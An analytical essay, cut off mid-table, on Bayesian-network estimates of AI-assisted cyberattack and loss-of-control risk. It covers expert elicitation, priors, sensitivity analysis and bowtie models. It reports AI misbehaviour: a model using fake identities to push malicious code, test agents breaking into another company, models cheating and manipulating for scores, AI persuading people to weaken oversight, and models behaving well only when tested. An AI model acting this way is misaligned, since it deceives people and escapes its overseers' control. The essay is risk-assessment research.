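SaferAI calls such a measurement a key risk indicator. It looked at two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had a language model mark the answers. It kept Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which SaferAI ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them, but no reliable measure of their difficulty, so a language model ranked the tasks in four ways and SaferAI merged the rankings.

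In October 2025, the best published scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The networks use these scores for their "state of the art" case and also include a "saturated" case, in which AI can solve every task. They cannot distinguish between two AI systems that can both solve every task.

Each benchmark is a root node with arrows to the factors it informs. The node's state is the hardest task the AI can solve. If the score is uncertain, an analyst can enter a probability for each state instead of choosing a single state. The table shows the nine technical stages of the ransomware attack, with estimates for AI at the level of late 2025. The estimates come from simulated experts, which are language models playing the part of specialists.

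| Stage | Benchmark | Most likely probability of success | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | BountyBench | 66% | 18–93% |
| Run malicious code | BountyBench | 61% | 10–92% |
| Gain administrator rights | BountyBench | 76% | 18–95% |
| Map the network | None | 81% | 71–88% |
| Spread to other machines | Cybench | 70% | 45–86% |
| Collect data | None | 90% | 75–95% |
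| Keep in contact with the malware | None | 93% | 81–97% |
| Send the data out | None | 91% | 73–97% |
| Encrypt the files | Cybench | 82% | 69–93% |

SaferAI did not link the four stages marked "none" to a benchmark. To save effort, it did not ask for new estimates where attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

Some of the existing links are weak. For instance, Murray and colleagues use Cybench to help estimate the size of the ransom, because some of its puzzles involve cryptography and better encryption might give the criminals more leverage in negotiations. They acknowledge that ransoms probably do not depend much on either benchmark.

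The probability that the whole attack succeeds is a chain like Carlsmith's:

P(success) = product of P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B), taken over all stages i

Here sᵢ means success at stage i, and B is the score on the relevant benchmark. Multiplying the most likely values in the table gives about 11%, compared with 6.4% without AI.

Each expert only has to assume that the attacker has just completed the previous stage. This is exact if nobody can complete a stage without having completed all the earlier ones. Otherwise, the expert should consider the attacker's whole history. An AI that is good at breaking in is probably also good at gaining administrator rights. Fixing the benchmark score already accounts for part of this dependence, because the score is a common cause of the stages.

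The shortcut also limits what the network can do. Experts never estimate how likely a stage is to succeed when the previous one has failed, so half the rows of a full table are missing. The missing rows don't affect the overall probability of success, since the attack fails if any stage fails. But Murray and colleagues point out that the network "cannot be used for arbitrary inference", such as finding the probability of success at one stage given success at another. The illustrative network can be used for this kind of inference, as when a weakness in the monitoring raised the probability that the model was capable.

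### Fifty estimates from each expert

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only the ransomware scenario for small companies. For each of five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty per factor, they answered a question of this form: if this is the hardest task an AI model can solve, and the criminals have full access to the model, how likely are they to succeed at this stage? With ten factors, each expert gave 50 estimates.

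The IDEA procedure (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is designed to reduce overconfidence. For every estimate, the experts gave the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they were that the true value lay within that range. They first worked alone and wrote down their reasons. Then they met online to discuss their disagreements, led by superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). Afterwards, each expert gave a second and final set of estimates. According to SaferAI, studying this one scenario took about eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

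The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Part of the reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 1, whereas a quantity has no upper limit.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one might expect if they knew their peers disagreed. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. A low correlation may be a sign of overconfidence but doesn't prove it, because a lone dissenter is sometimes right. Other oddities are easier to judge. One expert gave a value for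 a factor that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

The expert survey and the network also use different standards for solving a task. The survey instructions define "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times in ten, while the network's score is the hardest task that an AI completes in a single attempt. An AI that solves a task 60% of the time will pass a single attempt more often than not, and the network will then treat it as having the reliability the experts had in mind, which overstates its capability. Real models also don't solve tasks in strict order of difficulty, so SaferAI had to approximate when it converted a published score into a "hardest task".

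### Combining the answers without mixing the experts

A program turns each expert's range and best guess into a probability distribution. For probabilities it uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that can lean to either side. For quantities it uses a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched between a lowest value a and a highest value b, with its peak at the most likely value m. Its mean is

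(a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

Suppose the program fits a lowest value of 5 criminal groups, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 60. The mean is then 17.5, well above the best guess. For a probability with a long tail towards zero, such as the table's entry for running malicious code, the mean is below the best guess. The 11% above is therefore only a rough figure. Murray and colleagues warn that multiplying best guesses together does not give the average of the total risk, or any other useful statistic about it.

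The program then draws a value for every factor, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. In each round it picks one expert at random and takes all the values from that expert's distributions. Suppose one expert expects 100 groups that succeed 20% of the time, and another expects 10 groups that succeed 2% of the time. If each group makes one attack, the first expects 20 successes and the second 0.2, an average of 10.1. If the program picked an expert separately for each factor, it would also combine one expert's 100 groups with the other's 2%, and the average would fall to about 6. This would also hide how much the experts disagree, because half the draws would describe a scenario that neither expert believes.

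Keeping each expert's answers together preserves only the links between factors that come from differences between experts. The method does not model how the number of attackers tends to grow when attacks succeed more often, which Murray and colleagues list as a limitation. It also weights all nine experts equally, regardless of their skill at estimating.

The human panel's distribution is very lopsided. Its mean is higher than three-quarters of the draws, so a minority of very bad outcomes accounts for much of the expected damage.

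### Simulated experts and the other eight scenarios

SaferAI lacked the resources to run human panels for all nine scenarios, so it used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate experts from five invented profiles of security specialists. To test this, SaferAI compared the simulated experts with the human panel on the ransomware scenario.

For probabilities, the simulated experts' answers were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, they were up to 70% lower. These errors multiply, so if two of the three quantities are 70% too low, the total is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of what it should be, even if every probability is correct. The human panel's estimate of how much AI raises the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's.

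The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did, perhaps only because all five were profiles of the same model and their opinions were not independent. They also sometimes expected less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told it could solve all the easier ones too.

The headline result is that AI at the level of late 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur invoice fraud. But for eight of the nine scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect come from the simulated experts alone. The results for the two scenarios where expected damage did not rise, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, are also doubtful. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But their ranges also tended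 to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Where the baseline had a long upper tail, cutting it off lowers the mean, so the risk can appear to fall even if AI changes nothing.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the networks are more useful for comparisons, such as finding which stage of an attack most needs better defences. Even these comparisons leave out the possibility that defenders improve or that an AI model's safeguards stop an attacker.

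### Which way the arrow should point

In SaferAI's networks, the arrow runs from the benchmark score to the attacker's chance of success. In the illustrative network it runs the other way, from a hidden capability to the test result. For a single test, both forms can contain exactly the same information. The illustrative network gives the model a 30% prior probability of being capable, and the capability test is positive for 90% of capable models and 20% of others. We can turn the arrow round by making the result a root node:

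Probability of a positive result: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%
Capable, given a positive result: 0.27 ÷ 0.41 = 65.9%
Capable, given a negative result: 0.03 ÷ 0.59 = 5.1%

Either way, the probability of loss of control after a positive result is 1.32%.

The choice of parent changes the judgement experts have to make. If the score is the parent, they estimate the 65.9% directly from the score, in effect applying Bayes' rule in their heads. This is convenient because nobody has to define the hidden capability or find out how often the test is wrong, but the estimate contains a prior that the experts never state. If more capable models became common and the prior rose to 60%, the 65.9% would have to become 87.1%, even if the test's error rates stayed the same. An analyst can make that update by changing one number, the prior, if the hidden state is the parent, but the panel has to meet again if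 the score is the parent.

Adding tests also requires many more expert questions when scores are the parents. If each of SaferAI's ten factors depended on two benchmarks with five levels each, an expert would face 25 questions per factor and 250 in all. With three benchmarks, the total would be 1,250. When a hidden yes-or-no capability is the parent, each new five-level test adds only eight probabilities, four for each state of the capability, because the fifth follows from the other four. Murray and colleagues say they used one benchmark per factor because of this growth in the number of questions, and they suggest adding hidden factors in future.

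The best reason to prefer a hidden parent for loss of control is that the model under test may distort the result. SaferAI asks its question on the assumption that the AI can solve the task. This is reasonable for misuse, since evaluators and attackers both want the AI to perform as well as it can. But a model that recognises a propensity test may behave well only because it is being tested. The illustrative network represents this with node A, the second parent of the propensity result. If the score were the parent, each expert would have to allow for evaluation awareness separately in every answer, and readers could not tell how much any of them had allowed for it.

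Using a hidden parent requires error rates for the tests, which few people have measured. The analyst will often have to ask experts for these too, but an experiment could at least one day answer a question such as "how often would a model with a propensity to disable its monitor pass this test?"

### Asking experts for the total instead

This effort would be unnecessary if experts could estimate the total risk directly. In an online discussion of the networks, one critic argued that experts would probably do so more accurately than the networks can, especially if they had a detailed description of the AI model instead of two benchmark scores. Experts estimating the total can allow for anything they consider important. Successful attacks attract more attackers, and heavy losses lead companies to improve their defences, but the networks leave out both effects, which could change the answer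 a great deal.

SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. It also cited older studies in which estimates built from parts were better than direct ones, but conceded that these might not apply to AI risk. A single figure for the total doesn't show where the risk comes from. With a network, analysts can divide the increase among the factors by taking logarithms. If AI quadruples the number of attackers and doubles their chance of success, the risk rises eightfold, and two-thirds of the increase on a logarithmic scale is due to the number of attackers.

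The critic was unconvinced by the argument from agreement, because experts who agree on every part but still disagree about the total must disagree with how the network combines the parts, and the procedure hides that disagreement. SaferAI answered that experts asked a broad question may each imagine a different scenario, so some of their disagreement would be about what the question means.

Murray and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in their own method. Small steps are easier to estimate and correspond better to individual benchmarks, but with every split the modeller has to name particular routes and will miss some real ones. An expert who estimates a larger step may account for the missing routes without listing them. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step when dividing it further would add more error than it removes.

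Nobody has tested whether direct estimates or estimates combined from parts are more accurate for AI-assisted attacks. SaferAI concedes that errors in combining the parts could cancel out the benefit of asking easier questions, and would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use one to correct the other. That seems right for loss of control too. If a panel directly estimates 5% and the network built from the same panel's answers gives 0.5%, the experts have either misjudged one of the parts or know of a route to loss of control that the network lacks. Asking them which it is would be more useful than either figure.

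### What changes for loss of control

Murray and colleagues intended their method to cover loss of control too, but noted that such scenarios have no baseline. Ransomware existed before AI could help with it, so SaferAI could ask by what factor AI increases the damage. Loss of control can't happen without a powerful AI system, so the risk without one is zero and can't be multiplied by a factor to estimate the risk with one.

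SaferAI has since taken a more qualitative approach to this risk. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the STPA study of coding agents co-written by SaferAI researcher Jakub Kryś, argues that "every stage of this pipeline breaks down" for loss of control: there is no established list of steps like MITRE ATT&CK, no catastrophic case has happened, and propensity tests are too immature to serve as inputs.

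Three months later, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, showed that the first of these obstacles can sometimes be overcome. Their paper, *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, adapts SaferAI's approach to cases where an AI system persuades people to weaken their control over AI. In one of its five scenarios, an engineer accepts code with a security flaw, and in another, a security analyst suppresses important alerts.

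| In SaferAI's networks | In the persuasion scenarios |
|---|---|
| Number of attackers, and attacks per attacker | How often people face a decision that could weaken control |
| Probability that each stage of the attack succeeds | Probability that the person discusses the decision with an AI, that the AI tries to mislead them, that they are persuaded, and that the decision takes effect |
| Damage per successful attack | Harm that follows from the decision |

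In loss of control, whether the AI makes an attempt is itself uncertain, so its propensity is a factor in the chain. A ransomware gang, by contrast, already wants to attack, and AI affects how well it does so and perhaps how many gangs there are. Levy and colleagues describe a real case in which Anthropic's Mythos 5, during a hacking test by AISI in July 2026, created false online identities and pressed the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. People noticed and stopped it. But one incident is not enough to estimate a rate, which would also require knowing how many comparable chances the model had and didn't take.

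Some invented numbers show how the chain works, and where it differs from a count of criminals. Suppose engineers at a company make 500 risky code decisions a year and discuss 80% of them with an AI. The AI tries to mislead them in 0.1% of these discussions, succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and half of the resulting decisions take effect:

500 × 0.8 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.02 bad decisions per year

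If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one bad decision in a year is also about 2%. But the same model takes part in all 400 discussions, so the attempts share a common cause. The 0.1% might combine a 1% probability that the model is disposed to mislead people with a 10% probability that a disposed model tries to in any given discussion. The expected number of bad decisions is still 0.02, but the probability of at least one falls to about 0.9%, because a disposed model would cause about two a year and a model without that disposition would cause none. This makes no difference to SaferAI's formula, which gives an expected annual loss. But a network meant to give the probability of an event needs a separate node for the model's disposition, like M in the illustrative network.

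Levy and colleagues surveyed eight experts about their five scenarios. Most of the experts found most of the scenarios realistic, but they disagreed strongly about which was the riskiest. Almost every scenario was ranked first by at least one expert and last by another. The experts' written reasons help explain the disagreement. Those with low estimates tended to focus on obstacles, such as getting past monitors designed to detect manipulation. Those with high estimates seemed to assume that the AI had already overcome them, and considered how persuasive it would then be.

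So the experts were partly answering different questions, as SaferAI had feared would happen with broad ones. A panel on loss of control could separate these questions by asking first how likely an AI is to get past the monitors, and then how likely it is to persuade someone if it does. This need not take many questions, since the illustrative network requires only 15 probabilities, while each of SaferAI's experts made 50 estimates. But the tasks in propensity tests aren't ordered so that solving a hard one implies solving the easier ones, and the panel would have no record of past cases to start from.

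## How much the answer depends on elicited priors

In the illustrative network, the hardest input for experts to estimate is the probability that a capable model is disposed to attempt loss of control. The network uses 10%, but an assessor could find published arguments for 1% or 50%, and the final result changes almost in proportion to this input.

### Weak evidence and small priors

Turning a small prior into a large posterior takes a lot of evidence. Raising a probability from 0.1% to 10% changes the odds from 1:999 to 1:9, which requires a combined likelihood ratio of 999 ÷ 9 = 111. The positive capability test in the illustrative network has a ratio of 4.5, and three independent results of that strength give a combined ratio of only 91.

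Lowering the estimate can take far more results than raising it. If a model is known to recognise tests, a clean propensity result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95. It takes about 87 clean results to lower the probability that the model is disposed to misbehave from 10% to 0.1%.

If two assessors agree on the likelihood ratio but have different priors, the ratio between their odds stays the same after they update. If their priors are 0.1% and 10%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 111 raises them to 10% and 92.5%. Their probabilities end up close together only if the evidence is strong enough to push both towards 0% or 100%.

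Rerunning the illustrative network with other priors for the model's disposition, and the same three test results, shows the effect:

| Disposed, if capable | Disposed, if not capable | Loss of control before tests | After all three results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.16% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.60% | 1.67% |
| 50% | 10% | 3.0% | 9.4% |

The test results roughly triple the risk in every row, while going from the top row to the bottom raises it 57-fold. More tests of the same kind don't narrow this gap. After a positive capability test and ten clean propensity tests, the three priors give 0.046%, 0.48% and 3.1%, which are even further apart in relative terms.

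Test results can still outweigh the prior when they all agree. The network gives 1.5% with the lowest prior and three alarming results (a positive capability test, a failed propensity test and a weakness in the monitoring), but 0.12% with the highest prior and three reassuring results. The prior has the larger effect here because the actual results were mixed and the passed propensity test was weak evidence.

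### How far experts disagree

No published survey asks experts for this particular entry. The nearest evidence comes from estimates of larger events, and these estimates vary enormously.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. Respondents gave estimates for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of living people within five years. Their estimates depended on whether AI progress up to 2030 is slow, with AI remaining an assistant to human workers, or rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

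*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 participants considered 24 kinds of AI risk, including misalignment, and spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", began at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm.

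People at AI companies have also given public estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, estimated a 4% probability of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In November he put the probability of a broader event at "maybe 20 percent", as quoted in Wilkins's *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (2026).

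| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people | By 2030 | 0.08% (slow progress), 1% (rapid) |
| The same | The same | By 2050 | 1% (slow), 5% (rapid) |
| The same | The same | By 2100 | 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) |
| Average expert, Delphi study | Misalignment causes catastrophic harm | By 2030 | About 17%, or 9% with cost-effective safeguards |
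| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic loss of control | One year, three years | 4%, 15% |
| Christiano, November | Misalignment leaves people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally | One year | About 20% |

Some of these differences come from the definitions. A million deaths is a far lower threshold than 10% of humanity, so the Delphi study's 17% and the panel's 1% for 2030 don't contradict each other. One of these figures is also an average and the other a median. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the median is 1% but the average is 5.9%.

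Different definitions can't fully explain the gap, however. Any event that kills all humans also kills more than 10% of them, so Hubinger's figure should be the lower one. Instead, it is at least twice the 5% that the median expert gave, even assuming rapid progress, for the broader event by 2050.

The published summaries also understate the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures are medians, which don't show the spread among individuals. The Delphi study gives its highest-rated risk, dangerous capabilities, a 21.5% probability of catastrophe, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval describes uncertainty about the group's average, not the range of opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, and disagreed more about risks such as misalignment, which have no historical record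 on which to base an estimate. Its participants were specialists rating their own fields, and they may have been more worried than most.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the institute's panel, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Those forecasts were about AI in general. If the same split held for estimates of a model's disposition, a network built on one expert's distribution would leave out about half the uncertainty.

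*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects public estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. They range from safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to Yann LeCun's "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, who says 10% to 20%, calls such numbers wild guesses, and Christiano says any figure expresses a subjective opinion.

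None of these numbers could be used directly in a network about one model. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, Hubinger added that current models pose a "low" risk and that the worry is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. News reports can also change the period an estimate covers, as when the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* turned Hubinger's "next decade" into "this decade", which had little more than three years left.

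The reasons behind the estimates are more useful. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses debates between experts, traces disputes about extinction to different views of cause and effect and of the future, rather than to different values. In a debate with LeCun, for example, a central question was whether many well-behaved AI systems could make other systems' failures recoverable. A network can give such a question its own node, so that two assessors can see where they disagree.

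Someone arguing for a 1% prior might cite an essay in the Breakthrough Journal that finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. Someone arguing for 50% might cite Christiano's lectures, published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He argues that training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

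Both discuss the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. The Breakthrough Journal stresses that the agents had impossible tasks, a poorly secured test environment and disabled safeguards. Christiano thinks the break-in went almost as a takeover attempt would, although the agents lacked the ambition to take over. So the two sides disagree about the likelihood ratio as well as the prior, and the same evidence can push their estimates further apart.

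### Varying one number at a time

Sensitivity analysis shows which disagreements matter for the result. In its simplest form, an analyst changes one table entry, leaves the others alone and recalculates. Starting from the 1.67% after all three tests, halving and doubling six entries of the illustrative network gives:

| Entry | Original value | Result if halved | Result if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
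| Model is capable | 0.3 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Capable model is disposed | 0.10 | 0.83% | 3.4% |
| Incapable model is disposed | 0.02 | 1.67% | 1.68% |
| Oversight would fail against a capable model | 0.4 | 0.98% | 2.6% |
| Loss of control happens if all conditions hold | 0.5 | 0.84% | 3.3% |
| Capability test is positive for an incapable model | 0.2 | 1.9% | 1.3% |

An expert panel could skip the third entry, since an incapable model can't cause loss of control in this network whatever its disposition. The second and fifth entries matter most. But halving and doubling every entry treats them all as equally uncertain, which they rarely are. Developers could measure a capability test's false-positive rate fairly closely, while informed people's estimates of a model's disposition might differ fifty-fold. Each entry should vary over the range consistent with the evidence for it.

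Changing one number at a time also does not show the effect of several being wrong together. No single change in the table takes the result outside 0.83% to 3.4%, but the result is 0.11% with all six numbers at their favourable values and 13% with all six at their unfavourable ones.

These extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent. An analyst can estimate how unlikely by drawing all the inputs at random many times, as Pilditch's program did. But the errors may well be related, because an expert who is too optimistic about a model's disposition may also be too optimistic about its monitors. If they are, drawing each input separately will make the result look more certain than it is, because high values of some inputs will usually offset low values of others.

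### A narrow interval from uncertain inputs

A bowtie model published in June 2026 is a clear example. A bowtie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, the threats that could cause it on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers along each path. Here, the unwanted event is humans losing control of advanced AI by 2070. The model estimates its median probability at 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%, which is very narrow for an event that has never happened.

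For each threat, the model multiplies the probability that the threat arises by the probability that each barrier fails. It then adds up the six products.

| Threat | Most likely probability (range) | Barrier failure probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself repeatedly | 15% (10–20%) | 0.6, 0.4, 0.45 | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% (12–25%) | 0.5, 0.55, 0.4 | 2.0% |
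| AI only pretends to share human goals | 20% (15–30%) | 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% (8–18%) | 0.55, 0.5, 0.45 | 1.5% |
| AI defeats its shutdown mechanisms | 14% (10–20%) | 0.65, 0.6, 0.4 | 2.2% |
| People misuse AI as a weapon | 10% (5–15%) | 0.45, 0.55 | 2.5% |

The total is about 12.4%. The average over random draws is slightly higher, about 12.9%, because some ranges extend further up than down.

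Each barrier's failure probability can vary by 0.1 in either direction. The simulation draws every input independently from a triangular distribution, which peaks at the most likely value and falls to zero at the ends of the range. Each product then has a standard deviation of roughly a fifth of its average. The errors in the six products partly cancel when they are added, so the total has a standard deviation of about 9% of its average, or 1.1 percentage points. This implies a 90% interval of about 11% to 15%. That is slightly wider than the published interval, so independent draws from narrow ranges fully account for how narrow the published interval is.

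The opposite assumption is that all the inputs are high or low together. Setting every input to its 5th percentile gives 6.4%, and setting them all to their 95th gives 23.5%. This interval is more than five times as wide, although the individual ranges haven't changed. The truth probably lies between these two assumptions. But in the model's sensitivity analysis, moving only the six threat probabilities together to the ends of their ranges gives 8.2% and 17.9%, which is already inconsistent with the narrow interval.

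Some of the inputs must vary together because they describe the same thing. Techniques for keeping AI aligned as it becomes more capable are a barrier against three of the threats, and limits on computing power are a barrier against three, some of them the same. The simulation nevertheless draws a separate failure probability for a barrier on each threat path, as if the same alignment techniques could turn out badly on one path and well on another. Each shared barrier is a common cause and should be a single node.

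The ranges are also too narrow. According to the notes beside many of the barriers, the cited literature contains no direct figure. The containment range of 0.5 to 0.7, for instance, draws on informal role-play in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to let it out. A range of 0.2 to 0.9 would be as easy to defend.

Some agreement between the paper's result and expert estimates was inevitable, because the paper derives many of its inputs from the same surveys and reports, including Carlsmith's. The paper nonetheless treats this agreement as reassuring.

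### Which test would change the decision

Sensitivity analysis shows which numbers affect the result, but an assessor with a limited budget also wants to know which of them are worth investigating. The value of information is how much learning something would improve a decision on average, so it is zero for a finding that could never change the decision.

Suppose the company in the illustrative example would gain $14 million by releasing its model, and loss of control would cost $1.4 billion, the lower boundary of bounded loss of control. If the company cares only about the expected gain, it should release the model when the probability is below 1%. At 1.67% the expected loss is about $23 million, so it holds back. It could then look into one of three questions:

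| Question | Possible answers and resulting risk | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model pass another propensity test? | Yes (94% likely): 1.4%. No (6%): 5.9% | Nothing |
| Does the model recognise tests? | Yes (48%): 2.9%. No (52%): 0.58% | $3.1 million |
| Would oversight fail to stop an attempt? | Yes (53%): 3.2%. No (47%): 0% | $6.6 million |

Answering the first question has no value because the risk stays above 1% either way. For the second, there is a 52% chance that the model does not recognise tests, in which case the company would release it and gain $14 million minus an expected loss of about $8.1 million. The answer is therefore worth 52% of that difference, or $3.1 million. Both values are upper limits because they assume a perfectly reliable answer, and they leave out harm to anyone who doesn't share in the company's profit.

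The value of information also depends on the prior. With the 1% prior, the risk is 0.16% and the company releases the model whatever the answer to any of these questions. With the 50% prior, learning that the model doesn't recognise tests would still leave a risk of 3.6%, so only the question about oversight is worth paying for. Oversight is therefore the safest question to study for a company that can't settle on a prior, because the answer is valuable under two of the three priors and the company loses only the price of the study under the other.

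### Ranges, belief functions and possibility

Some critics object to asking for a single prior at all. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) distinguishes randomness, such as which side of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the sides. Lohn argues that AI risk is dominated by ignorance, which probability handles poorly.

The smallest change from using a single prior is to use a range. An assessor who thinks the probability of a dangerous disposition is somewhere between 1% and 50% runs the network at both ends and reports 0.16% to 9.4%. This reflects the assessor's uncertainty, but a company with a 1% limit can't tell from it whether the risk is within the limit. Evidence can't narrow a range of 0 to 100%, which an assessor might use to express complete ignorance, because a prior of exactly 0% or 100% stays the same however strong the evidence is.

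Lohn favours belief functions, also called Dempster–Shafer theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. Lohn's example is a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief that a star will come up is 1/6, since only one side is known to have a star. The plausibility is 4/6, since the three unseen sides might also have stars. Someone who generalises from the visible sides would give a probability of 1/3.

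For AI risk, Lohn proposes asking experts for three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. Dividing the first number by the sum of the first two gives a probability. Answers of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 give 25%, and so do answers of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, but an expert who gives the second set has hardly any evidence either way. This could explain part of the disagreement between experts. In a study Lohn cites, one group's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe was 250 times the other's (25% against 0.1%). Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same certainty that a catastrophe would happen, 0.0005, and disagreed only about the evidence against one and how much they didn't know.

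The drawback becomes clear when an analyst combines experts' judgments. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain, on independent evidence. If each expert's remaining weight represents ignorance, the combined belief in a catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%, and the plausibility is 100%. If it instead represents certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts agree on a catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, agree on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and conflict with weight 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales, which gives 0.03 ÷ 0.71 = 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

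The combined belief can range from 3% to 32%, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst chose. If the experts relied on the same papers, neither rule applies and the analyst needs a third. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxical results and that people have had less practice judging belief than probability.

Possibility theory, which Lohn mentions but does not develop, gives every outcome a degree of possibility between 0 and 1, and at least one outcome must be fully possible. In its standard form, the possibility that several unrelated conditions all hold is the lowest of their individual possibilities. If a capable model is fully possible, a dangerous disposition has a possibility of 0.3 and failed oversight has one of 0.8, all three together have a possibility of 0.3. Splitting a condition into smaller ones can lower the result when probabilities are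 multiplied, but it doesn't automatically do so here. However, adding a second, equally unreliable safeguard doesn't lower the result either, and an analyst can't multiply a possibility by the size of a loss to get an expected loss.

### Whether other methods avoid the prior

Defenders of Bayesian networks can reply that every method that leads to a decision contains a prior, and that a network at least makes it explicit. Lohn's own conversion supports them. It divides the first number by the sum of the first two, which is the same as treating their ratio as a likelihood ratio and starting from a prior of 50%. Lohn notes that ignorance effectively acts as a uniform prior. An expert who gives 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 gets 25% this way, but someone who started from a 1% probability of catastrophe would get about 0.3% from the same evidence.

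A company's decision to release a model can also imply a prior. If the company in the example accepts at most a 1% risk and releases its model after these three results, it is acting as if the probability that a capable model is disposed to attempt loss of control is below about 6%. Finding this break-even value is often easier than agreeing on a prior, because experts whose priors are 1% and 4% would make the same decision.

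The reply doesn't show that the prior is right, and the break-even value depends on the other probabilities in the network. If loss of control were certain whenever its conditions held, instead of 50% likely, the break-even value would fall from 6% to 3%, and the expert's estimate of 4% would be above it instead of below.

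## Checking the output against observed failures

Weather forecasters can check their probabilities by counting how often it rains. Their forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which they gave a 30% chance, and the same holds for the other percentages. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so a single dry day doesn't show that 30% was wrong.

There are almost no cases of loss of control to check an estimate against. In the illustrative network, priors of 1% and 10% for a capable model's disposition led to final estimates of 0.16% and 1.67%. A year without loss of control favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.015 (0.9984 ÷ 0.9833). Favouring it by 10 to 1 would take about 150 similar AI models each running for a year without loss of control, even if their outcomes were independent. One loss of control would favour the higher estimate about as strongly,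 but the point of the estimate is to prevent it. Assessors therefore have to test their networks on more frequent events, such as failures in simulations and incidents that stopped short of loss of control.

### A score tested on simulated failures

In 2026 Huang and colleagues published such a test, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They divided loss of control into three factors, much like METR's motive, means and opportunity, and split these into 13 aspects. They measured the aspects with 29 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1.

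| Factor | Aspects | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
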